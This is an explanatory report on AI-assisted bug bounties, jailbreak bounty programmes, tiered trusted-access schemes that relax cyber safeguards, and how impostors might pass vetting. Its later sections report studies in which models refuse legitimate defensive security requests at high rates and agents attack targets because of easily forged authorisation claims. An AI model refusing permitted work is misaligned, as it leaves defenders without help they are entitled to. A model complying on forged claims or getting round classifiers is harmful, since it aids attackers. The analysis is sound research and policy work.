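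Stenberg's team could dismiss an obviously bad report in minutes, but polished ones took much longer. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on a report, so a convincing false one could take up to twelve hours of work. HackerOne's penalties didn't help much, because a newcomer who lost points could open another account the following week. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

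Stenberg said many of the people who sent these reports seemed to believe they were helping. A false report is therefore poor evidence of malice, though it wastes just as much time when the sender means well.

The junk reports then largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the confirmed share back at 15–16% by April, although nearly every report showed signs of AI help and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Removing the money may have driven off some opportunists, but better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement, because people from more than two dozen other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend.

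True and false reports alike are now well written, so companies ask for something they can run. GitHub accepts AI-assisted findings but wants a working proof of concept, which shows that the flaw does real damage. Jailbreaks are slightly easier to check because staff can try a prompt in a minute, but an expert needs much longer to decide whether the model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

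Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who have to fix the flaws. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by May, curl was getting more than one report a day and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. The project later stopped accepting reports for a month. When it reopened in August, it received only seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 8 August.

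Larger organisations have restricted reporting too:

- HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, because AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than projects could handle them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).
- Apple limited the number of open reports in August, as Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reports.
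- Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reported in October.

A pause like Google's treats everyone equally because nobody can report through the programme, whereas sorting people by track record keeps it open to those who already have one.

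### GitHub's public and private programmes

For reports filed from 27 July, GitHub (2026) cut its public bounties and created a permanent invitation-only programme with higher pay, faster responses and closer contact with its engineers.

| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

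GitHub cut its public bug bounty rates by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It had previously paid anyone who reported a critical flaw $20,000 to $30,000 or more.

To qualify for the private programme, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A newcomer who qualifies with two high-severity findings earns $10,000 for them, while an established member would earn $40,000. The difference is only $5,250 for a newcomer who qualifies with seven low-severity findings.

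GitHub also set a minimum Signal for the public programme. People who haven't reached it get up to four initial submissions, the fewest that can produce a Signal, because HackerOne calculates one only after more than three closed reports. If two of a newcomer's four reports describe real flaws that somebody else reported first, she has used half her submissions and earned no Signal for either.

Still, GitHub's entry rule is public and depends only on findings, so a self-taught teenager who finds one critical flaw qualifies.

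Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company raised its security rewards in November and added a five-tier scheme with larger bonuses at higher tiers, so a regular contributor may earn more than a newcomer for the same flaw. An exceptional critical finding can earn a base payment of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

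### Invitations to jailbreak a model

Selection for jailbreak bounties involves more discretion. In spring 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to stop Claude from giving out information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic brought back researchers from its 2024 programme and took applications from experienced red teamers and people with demonstrated expertise in jailbreaking. The bounty ran until 18 May, and participants then moved to a successor programme that tested Claude Opus 4.

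Anthropic gave its detailed instructions only to the people it selected, and the public announcement sets no secrecy terms. Anthropic also reported no results when it closed the round. It had published results from the 2024 programme, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a similar challenge to everyone, and within a week four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 filters also refused many more harmless questions and so were harder to beat. Still, the comparison suggests that an open contest can attract capable people whom an invitation list would miss.

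OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has stricter published terms. It opened in April and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

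In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must state their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not report whether anyone had won.

A strong reason for secrecy on this subject is that it keeps dangerous prompts from spreading. But it also prevents a successful participant from citing her best work when she applies elsewhere. If her jailbreak also works on Claude and Gemini, an agreement that covers all findings could stop her from warning Anthropic and Google without OpenAI's permission. And if OpenAI failed to fix the problem, she could not complain in public as Kuszmar did.

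OpenAI chose its partners differently for an internal security sprint it announced on 2 November 2026. Outside researchers and security firms will work with OpenAI staff, using the company's models to attack its defences. The target is OpenAI's own systems, so the sprint isn't a jailbreak bounty, and contracts with the partners will set any rewards and secrecy terms. OpenAI was still planning the sprint at the time of the announcement and had no results.

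OpenAI named Cathedral as its partner one week after the firm's disputed intrusion into Anthropic's business systems became public. OpenAI evidently considered the firm good at breaking into AI companies. The same episode can improve or damage a firm's track record depending on who judges it, and the victim's rival has less reason than the victim to care about broken rules.

### Who loses when reputation decides

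Newcomers lose most directly, through lower pay and limits on submissions. AI developers may also ask for jailbreaking experience that their own terms of service forbid people to acquire. In the conference talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) pointed out that companies explicitly permitted such research only through selective access programmes. He added that researchers without connections to the leading laboratories may fear losing future jobs at those companies as well as being banned.

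Pseudonymous researchers do reasonably well on bounty platforms, where a score belongs to a username. One of curl's five most-rewarded researchers is listed only as "z2_". OpenAI's biology bounty asks for a name and an affiliation, so someone like Pliny the Liberator might have to give up his anonymity to apply, even though his public record leaves little doubt about his skill.

The evidence about people outside rich countries is mostly indirect. Requiring a ChatGPT account excludes anyone in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. Asking for an affiliation probably favours people at universities and companies that the developer's staff have heard of. Reputation scores may reduce these disadvantages, because HackerOne calculates them only from a person's reports. A tester in Lagos with no degree can outscore a well-known consultant in London, but only by reporting the kinds of flaw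 that earn points.

In announcing these bounties, Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise to tell applicants why they were rejected. A researcher who recently embarrassed the company therefore can't tell whether it rejected her for inexperience or for her last article. Even if the company has never punished anyone for criticism, people who depend on its invitations have a reason to be careful about criticizing it. Loyalty bonuses could add to the pressure, since researchers who regularly report vulnerabilities have more income to lose from a public quarrel.

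### Why developers use invitations, and what could be fairer

Anthropic said it invited participants so that it could give them timely feedback. With a smaller group, its staff can read every submission properly. A developer also has good reason not to show an unreleased safeguard to strangers, who could study it before it is in use.

This second reason is much weaker for a released model, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it without an invitation. Turning down an applicant denies her permission and a chance at the prize, but she can still use the model.

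Relying on proven people can also mean missing many valid findings. In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, the project made 69 payments to 27 people. Harry Sintonen earned 25 of them, which is a good argument for looking after experts. But another 25 went to people who had only one or two rewarded findings each. If curl had accepted reports only from its five best researchers, it would have lost more than a third of its paid findings.

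Several remedies would keep some selection but disadvantage outsiders less. The safe harbor that Longpre and his colleagues proposed would cover anyone who followed its rules, invited or not. Invitations would then decide who gets early access and prizes, while anyone could test released models under those rules without fearing a ban. About 350 researchers signed an open letter calling for basic protections and fairer access. A second way to get in touch, such as the Node.js Slack channel, also helps people with low scores, as long as somebody answers them.

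Stenberg suspects that projects will need to share information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere. A shared record would let a good reporter who is new to a project bring her reputation with her, but it would also spread one maintainer's unfair judgement to all the others. Some people have suggested charging a fee for each report, perhaps refundable if the report is sound. A fee that seems trivial in Stockholm could be a serious expense elsewhere, and Stenberg rejected the idea for curl partly because it would keep out some people with legitimate findings.

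Better filtering of reports would reduce the need to judge the people who submit them. HackerOne now offers AI tools that check incoming findings, and its chief executive, Kara Sprague, has warned companies against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

According to Quinn, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is open to newcomers but generally excludes jailbreaks, and its top reward is $7,500. For jailbreaks, a developer could let any applicant attack a model that guards something harmless, such as an invented password, and invite those who succeed. That would let unknown and pseudonymous people prove their skill without a famous employer. It would not show that they are honest, so a developer might still want to know who they are before letting them test safeguards related to biological weapons.

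## Identity checks and tiered access to models

Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted-access programmes for people who want their models to help with riskier security work. These programmes relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. Everyone else gets the default safeguards, which treat the same request the same way whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a ransomware gang.

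### What the filters block by default

Default access depends largely on classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block whatever looks dangerous. A classifier has the text of the conversation but can't check a user's claims against a contract or passport. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published the four categories of security work that it trains its classifiers to distinguish.

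| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining extra privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
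| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic separates prohibited from dual-use work by judging whether attackers or defenders gain more. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques. For example, a tester may hide from a client's antivirus software to see whether a real intruder could. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because attackers would benefit far more. For high-risk dual-use work, it thinks legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier can't establish either.

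Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but wants to allow searches for those that many models can find. As other models improve, the same request may go from too dangerous at launch to acceptable a few months later.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow, which it calls the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer attackers through but also stops more defenders. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

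Some safeguards send a request to another model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, describes how the company rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. Fable 5 likewise passed some security and biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8 at its launch in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Developers also train models to refuse, so removing the classifier doesn't guarantee a researcher an answer.

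### How much legitimate work the filters stop

The developers don't dispute that they turn away honest people. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

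It is much harder to say how often rerouting affects security work. OpenAI expected its early-2026 rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but most traffic has nothing to do with security. If 1% of requests concerned security, a filter that stopped half of them would affect only 0.5% of traffic.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with the classifiers switched off, so the model's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for vetted users, completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

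The test shows how much approval changes the answer to the riskiest requests. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that reads a browser's saved cookies without triggering the computer's permission prompt, which a penetration tester might need but a thief could also use. The results are not a false-rejection rate, because the test does not measure how often the default filters block legitimate work, such as a hospital investigating its own break-in.

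To calculate that, a developer would need to know which blocked requests came from people with permission to do the work, and the filter exists in its present form because the developer doesn't know. Anthropic or OpenAI could estimate the figure by running the default classifiers on requests from approved members of their trusted-access programmes, without blocking anything, and publishing the share that would have been blocked.

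### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme first offered a single level of access to people whose dual-use work the classifiers interrupted. On 6 October 2026, the company replaced it with three tiers. All three include the Mythos models, which Anthropic had previously reserved for selected organisations under Project Glasswing. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

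| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
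| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID (not a photocopy), and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work, and organisations attest that they protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

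Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant tests security professionally. A testing firm can qualify with any one of these, in its own name:

- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation entitled to assign CVE identifiers
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association
- a recent CVE credit
- a testing accreditation, such as those from the industry body CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme.

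A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has lasted at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

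Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with somebody other than the applicant, such as a link to a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot "usually isn't enough". This is sensible, since an impostor can easily write an impressive LinkedIn profile but can't add himself to CREST's register. The accepted proofs still differ a good deal in strength. A single CVE credit shows that a firm once found a real flaw and that somebody acknowledged it. Accreditation is much stronger evidence because the accreditor examines how the firm works.

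Anthropic relies mainly on the applicant's word for some conditions. Red Team applicants attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. Anthropic can use software to enforce the rules on access keys, but not to verify that a firm in another country checked its new tester's criminal record.

Once approved, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review requests that automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme internally without having their data retained. Anthropic plans to let other eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

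No tier allows mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is shorter than Fable 5's list of prohibited uses and doesn't include hiding from antivirus software, though Anthropic doesn't present it as complete. An approved red team may therefore be able to do some work that no one was allowed to do when Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers.

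Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Those who apply for an upper tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of their request.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The organisation must show that it has authority to test systems of this kind and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't specify whether US officials can veto an applicant or only advise. The difference matters to an applicant such as a Brazilian bank, which may not want to describe the weak points of its payment system to a foreign government.

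An earlier version of the guide, also from October, gave more of Anthropic's reasons for refusing organisations. Anthropic considered the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether the organisation's customers were mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Project Glasswing's existing members were to move into the Specialized tier without a fresh review for current models. Anthropic has since removed these reasons for refusal from the guide but may still apply them. If so, applicants now know less about how Anthropic will judge them.

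### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started earlier, announcing a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. By April, vetted defenders had access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers called Blue and Red.

Daybreak Blue covers mostly defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that patches work. It reduces refusals on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and research, and includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking tasks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may have access to Red as an exception.

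The restriction on individuals matters more with each new model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals therefore get fewer refusals only on models less capable than OpenAI's best. Anthropic instead gives even its lowest tier the newest Mythos models and varies what each tier may do with them.

Individual applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves to OpenAI's website that its holder is logging in.

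The key must store its secret code in a form that nobody can copy to another device, and it must send OpenAI signed information that lets the company check which model of key it is. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI first told existing members to comply by 1 September and later extended the deadline to 1 October. Anyone who removes the key or turns off the extra account security can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

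A hardware key connects today's login to the person who passed the identity check, even if someone has since stolen that person's password. Without it, an ID check in March would be poor evidence of who was using the account in November. The key does not reveal its owner's intentions, and requiring one can also hurt honest users. OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose their accounts.

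Organisations apply to OpenAI through an administrator, who also passes an ID check and supplies basic business information. Under the contract on OpenAI's Lithuanian application page, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a false statement in the application is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion without a refund, and the customer must cover certain third-party claims, without limit, if anyone misuses its login details. This liability clause works as a costly signal because a real firm with assets and insurers would care very much about it, though a criminal hiding behind a shell company might not.

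Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI's guidance does not name the excluded countries. OpenAI's contract separately forbids help to sanctioned entities. Someone in an unsupported region can still use ChatGPT with the standard safeguards, but she cannot join the programme, whatever evidence she provides about her work.

OpenAI released the newest model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it and must connect from network addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance.

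In April 2025, Google also limited access to a security model, offering the experimental Sec-Gemini v1 free to selected organisations and professionals for research. This trial is less comparable to the two programmes that lift safeguards from general-purpose models, because it involved a specialised system.

### Three applicants

A penetration-testing firm with eight employees and a recent CVE credit in its own name would meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for Red Team Access, but that doesn't guarantee approval. The firm would also attest to its background checks and network controls, and it might get Defense Access while it waits.

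Approval for Red Team Access still wouldn't let the firm test clients' networks, which is its main job, because by default members may use the programme only on their own organisation's systems. To test a client's network, the firm has to apply again for approval as a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic's targets for the two reviews are two weeks and about one week, so the whole process would take at least three weeks, and Red Team reviews are running late.

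OpenAI would consider the same firm for Daybreak Red. It allows tests on other people's systems with the owner's explicit authorisation, so the firm's staff can apparently test a client's network if the client consents. But OpenAI also bars Daybreak from "customer-facing workflows" and directs companies with such work to a partner programme. A report that the firm's own employees write is probably permitted, but the firm would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on that interpretation.

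An independent bug hunter has a quicker but more limited route. She can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on a Pro plan by submitting her passport and possibly a selfie, and may get a decision in two days. Bug bounty research counts as internal use, so she needs no second approval.

She runs into difficulty once she has found a vulnerability. Defense Access covers checking that a vulnerability is real, but Anthropic lists writing exploits under Red Team Access. GitHub and other companies require a working demonstration before they pay, and a demonstration is a small exploit. She can finish her report if the classifier treats her demonstration as validation. If it treats it as exploit development, she can't, because Red Team Access isn't open to individuals. She could set up a company and earn a CVE credit in its name, which seems to meet the rule for testing firms, though a reviewer might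 doubt that one person counts as a firm.

A researcher could get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI if she lives in a supported region and buys a hardware key. A self-taught 17-year-old could not get it, even though a single critical finding could get him into GitHub's private bounty programme.

A pseudonymous jailbreaker such as Pliny the Liberator would find it hardest to apply and would gain the least. Neither company appears to require members to use their real names in public, so he could in principle show his passport privately and keep posting under his pseudonym. But he would be giving his legal name to a company he regularly embarrasses. Anthropic also wants the name on any evidence to match the person it is verifying, and all his best evidence is under his pseudonym.

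If he were approved, the model would do more security work for him without a jailbreak. But he wants to show that anyone can get past the safeguards on an ordinary account. An approved account would make his demonstrations worthless, because Anthropic deliberately permits those answers for verified users.

### Whether members may attack the safeguards themselves

Both programmes certify roughly the same things: that the applicant is a real person or organisation, plausibly does security work, and has reasonable protection against account theft. They give members more help in testing other systems, but neither authorises them to test the model's own safeguards.

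Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to members. Only the cybersecurity safeguards change, so a member who asks about biological weapons faces the same filters as everyone else. Anthropic doesn't list jailbreaking Claude as permitted work in any tier, and a member who tries it could lose access if the company considers it a violation.

OpenAI takes a similar position, based on its rules about authorisation. Daybreak members may test only systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and OpenAI forbids dual-use work that lacks or exceeds authorisation. The safeguards on GPT-6 Sol belong to OpenAI, so testing them requires its explicit authorisation. Approval for Daybreak authorises a researcher to use the model on her client's network, but nothing in the published terms extends that approval to attacking the model.

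A jailbreaker has to look for permission elsewhere, in the bug bounties and safe harbors that cover model research. Anthropic set up a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and proposed a scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
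- How much effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

On the last question, a jailbreak can score zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. The same prompt could therefore receive a lower overall rating because of who found it and what they did next.

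Governments have had clearer permission to test models than independent researchers have. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its hacking abilities and its safeguards. An independent researcher cannot get permission to evaluate the safeguards by proving that she evaluates hacking abilities.

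### What identity adds to a classifier

The main argument for these programmes is that better classifiers can reduce mistakes about what a request means, but can't determine facts missing from the text, such as whether the target's owner agreed to a test. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had not built safeguards robust enough to release models with such strong hacking abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

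Timing is another argument for tiered access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before similar offensive abilities become widely available. Defenders would lose that opportunity if the models were either withheld from everyone or released to everyone.

Identity checks can reduce wrongful rejections, but they may also let some criminals through. Suppose 1,000 people want a model to write exploits, 950 for authorised work and 50 for crime. Refusing everybody wrongly rejects 950 people. If 600 of the honest users and two of the criminals pass an identity check, wrongful rejections fall to 350, but two criminals gain access. That trade-off is worthwhile if the exploits resemble ones that anybody can download, but far too risky if they could shut down a power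 grid, which is a reason for Anthropic to demand more evidence at each higher tier.

The 350 include researchers who never apply because they live in an ineligible country, distrust the ID check or give up when they read the requirements. A developer that counts only its rejected applicants would miss them.

Identity checks can also help after a developer gives access to the wrong person. If a verified user attacks a hospital, the developer may be able to give investigators a name and a record of the requests. That should deter someone with a career to lose, but it does much less to deter a criminal who used someone else's documents. A developer also can't tell from a passport whether a qualified tester will later go beyond what her contract allows.

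### Privacy, exclusion and the developer's discretion

In *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for access to Claude without its usual filters. This monitoring may expose information more sensitive than a passport scan. A penetration tester's prompts can contain her client's network plans and unpatched flaws, so a thief who obtained the developer's retained data could learn where to break in. Her contract with the client may also forbid her to share this information.

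Developers can reduce this risk, but they would find it hard to stop retaining data without also losing the monitoring that makes approval safer. Storing the data under the customer's control would help large companies. OpenAI lets some customers with a zero-retention arrangement use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. An individual on a monthly subscription is unlikely to have either option.

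O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies with money for compliance, but not the open-source projects they depend on, which lack such budgets. The maintainers then receive reports of all the flaws that the companies' tools find. This objection fits GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved organisations can use, but it doesn't apply to every programme, because independent maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

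Cost is probably the easiest part of the problem to solve. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders in February, and in September its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Subsidies don't help researchers in regions OpenAI excludes, or experienced individuals whom Anthropic limits to its lowest tier.

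Those limits may sometimes be justified. An organisation has a registration, an insurer and staff who might notice a colleague's misconduct, and an individual may have none of these. But being an organisation is only a rough indicator of trustworthiness. An employee of a large firm can misuse access too. Anthropic also lets a firm add people after approval without a new application, provided they belong to the team the firm named and meet the tier's requirements.

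The objection about discretion seems the most serious, because the companies that write the rules also sell the models. Axios reported that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview, and the company then extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Eight of the 17 companies that OpenAI named as early participants in April were banks or investment firms. Large banks are good candidates for access because an attack on one could hurt millions of people, but they are also valuable customers for the AI companies.

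OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. One factor it weighs is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This standard would favour almost any large company over almost any individual, and it lets a developer turn down a competitor or a critic without admitting why.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or tell applicants which check they failed. The company also removed some people's Daybreak Blue access after a technical problem in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply but did not promise to restore their access, so people who had done nothing wrong had to prove their eligibility again.

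Anthropic has been more open about the possibility of mistakes. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the older single-level programme, it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The current guide recommends reapplying with stronger evidence. That works for a firm that forgot to attach its certificate, but not for an applicant who already sent everything she had and, without a reason for the refusal, can't tell what would count as stronger evidence.

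The one good reason to keep the checks secret is that a detailed explanation could teach an impostor how to pass next time. A developer could still tell an applicant which broad requirement she failed, such as identity, location or professional evidence, and let someone outside the company review the full file. It could also publish how many people it rejects in each category and how many succeed on appeal, which would help outsiders judge whether it is turning away attackers or just people who have no company backing them.

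## How attackers pass as researchers

A developer can't count the attackers among the applicants it approves, because a successful impostor looks like any other member. How many get in depends largely on how difficult or expensive the evidence is to fake and how much they gain from being accepted.

### When evidence separates researchers from impostors

Evidence separates the two groups when both of these inequalities hold:

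- For a researcher: cost of producing the evidence < benefit of acceptance
- For an impostor: cost of faking the evidence + (chance of exposure × penalty) > benefit of acceptance

Applying for access to a model has to be worth the effort for genuine researchers, or they won't bother, but not for impostors. The two groups usually benefit differently from access, since a model that writes exploits may save a tester a week's work but earn a criminal a ransom.

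A verbal claim almost never satisfies the second inequality. Typing "I'm a security researcher" takes almost no effort, and the usual penalty for lying is a refusal or the loss of an account that took minutes to open.

A government ID works better, provided it belongs to the person who presents it. Suppose, with invented figures, that access is worth $20,000 to a fraudster, and that using his own passport carries a one in ten risk of a prosecution he would pay $500,000 to avoid. The expected penalty is $50,000, so he stays away. But if he can buy somebody else's verified account for $500, the police will look for its owner first, and the fraud becomes worthwhile. Most researchers who show ID give up only a few minutes and some privacy, but one who works under a pseudonym may give up more than acceptance is worth.

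Attackers find flaws for a living, so they can earn a CVE credit by reporting one they can spare. An established researcher already has a credit, but a beginner may need months to earn one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose automated search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network appliances in one month. The group could have reported the least useful of these and lost very little.

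Years of public work are the hardest evidence to fake. A real researcher would have done the work anyway, whereas an impostor does it only to win trust. The effort deters most criminals, but an organisation with salaried staff and a valuable target might still find it worthwhile. The same record can therefore be enough to justify granting a small privilege but not a large one.

### A small error rate in a large pool

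Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted-access programme and 200 of them are malicious. Its vetting check passes 95% of the genuine applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. Later, malicious applicants learn what the reviewers look for, and 60% of them pass. These figures are illustrative.

| | Impostors pass 10% of the time | Impostors pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants admitted | 9,310 | 9,310 |
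| Attackers admitted | 20 | 120 |
| Total rejected | 670 | 570 |
| Genuine applicants among the rejected | 490 (73%) | 490 (86%) |

The share of members who are attackers rises from about one in 467 to about one in 79. The developer would have trouble noticing this because it sees only the total number of rejections, which falls from 670 to 570. That drop might suggest that more honest people are applying.

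In both cases, most rejected applicants are genuine because genuine applicants outnumber attackers by 49 to 1. A reviewer who assumes that anyone who fails the check probably has bad intent would be wrong about nearly three-quarters of them, even before the impostors improve.

### What models do with a claimed profession or purpose

Many decisions about who gets help never reach a human reviewer. A user tells a model who they are or why they are asking, and the model answers or refuses. Experiments on such claims give conflicting results.

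*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned having permission or being on the defending team, and 11.6% otherwise. Among requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 50% of those that mentioned permission or the defending team and 28.7% of the rest.

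Students may have mentioned permission mostly when a request sounded alarming, which would explain some of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore rephrased refused requests without the statements of permission, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of the fall could be due to chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Judging by the published rates, only around 135 of the requests contained such a statement, so the size of the effect is also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers make them so often. If so, impostors have made models more likely to refuse honest people who describe their work.

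More formal claims seem to have the opposite effect on newer models. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents by asking them to attack web pages with planted flaws. In one test, the pages appeared to belong to real government, healthcare, power and transport websites. Six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%.

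Jones and colleagues then asked the models why they had complied. The most common reasons included the authorisation and scope set out in the prompt, which resembled the language of a real testing contract. For three weaker models, the "security researcher" role in the prompt was enough. In a harder test, limited to reconnaissance and a testing plan, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that was not in the prompt. These explanations came after the decision, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of responses to the same prompt with and without the claim would be. Afterwards Claude Opus 4.5 asked for documents proving authorisation, which Jones and colleagues point out anyone could easily forge.

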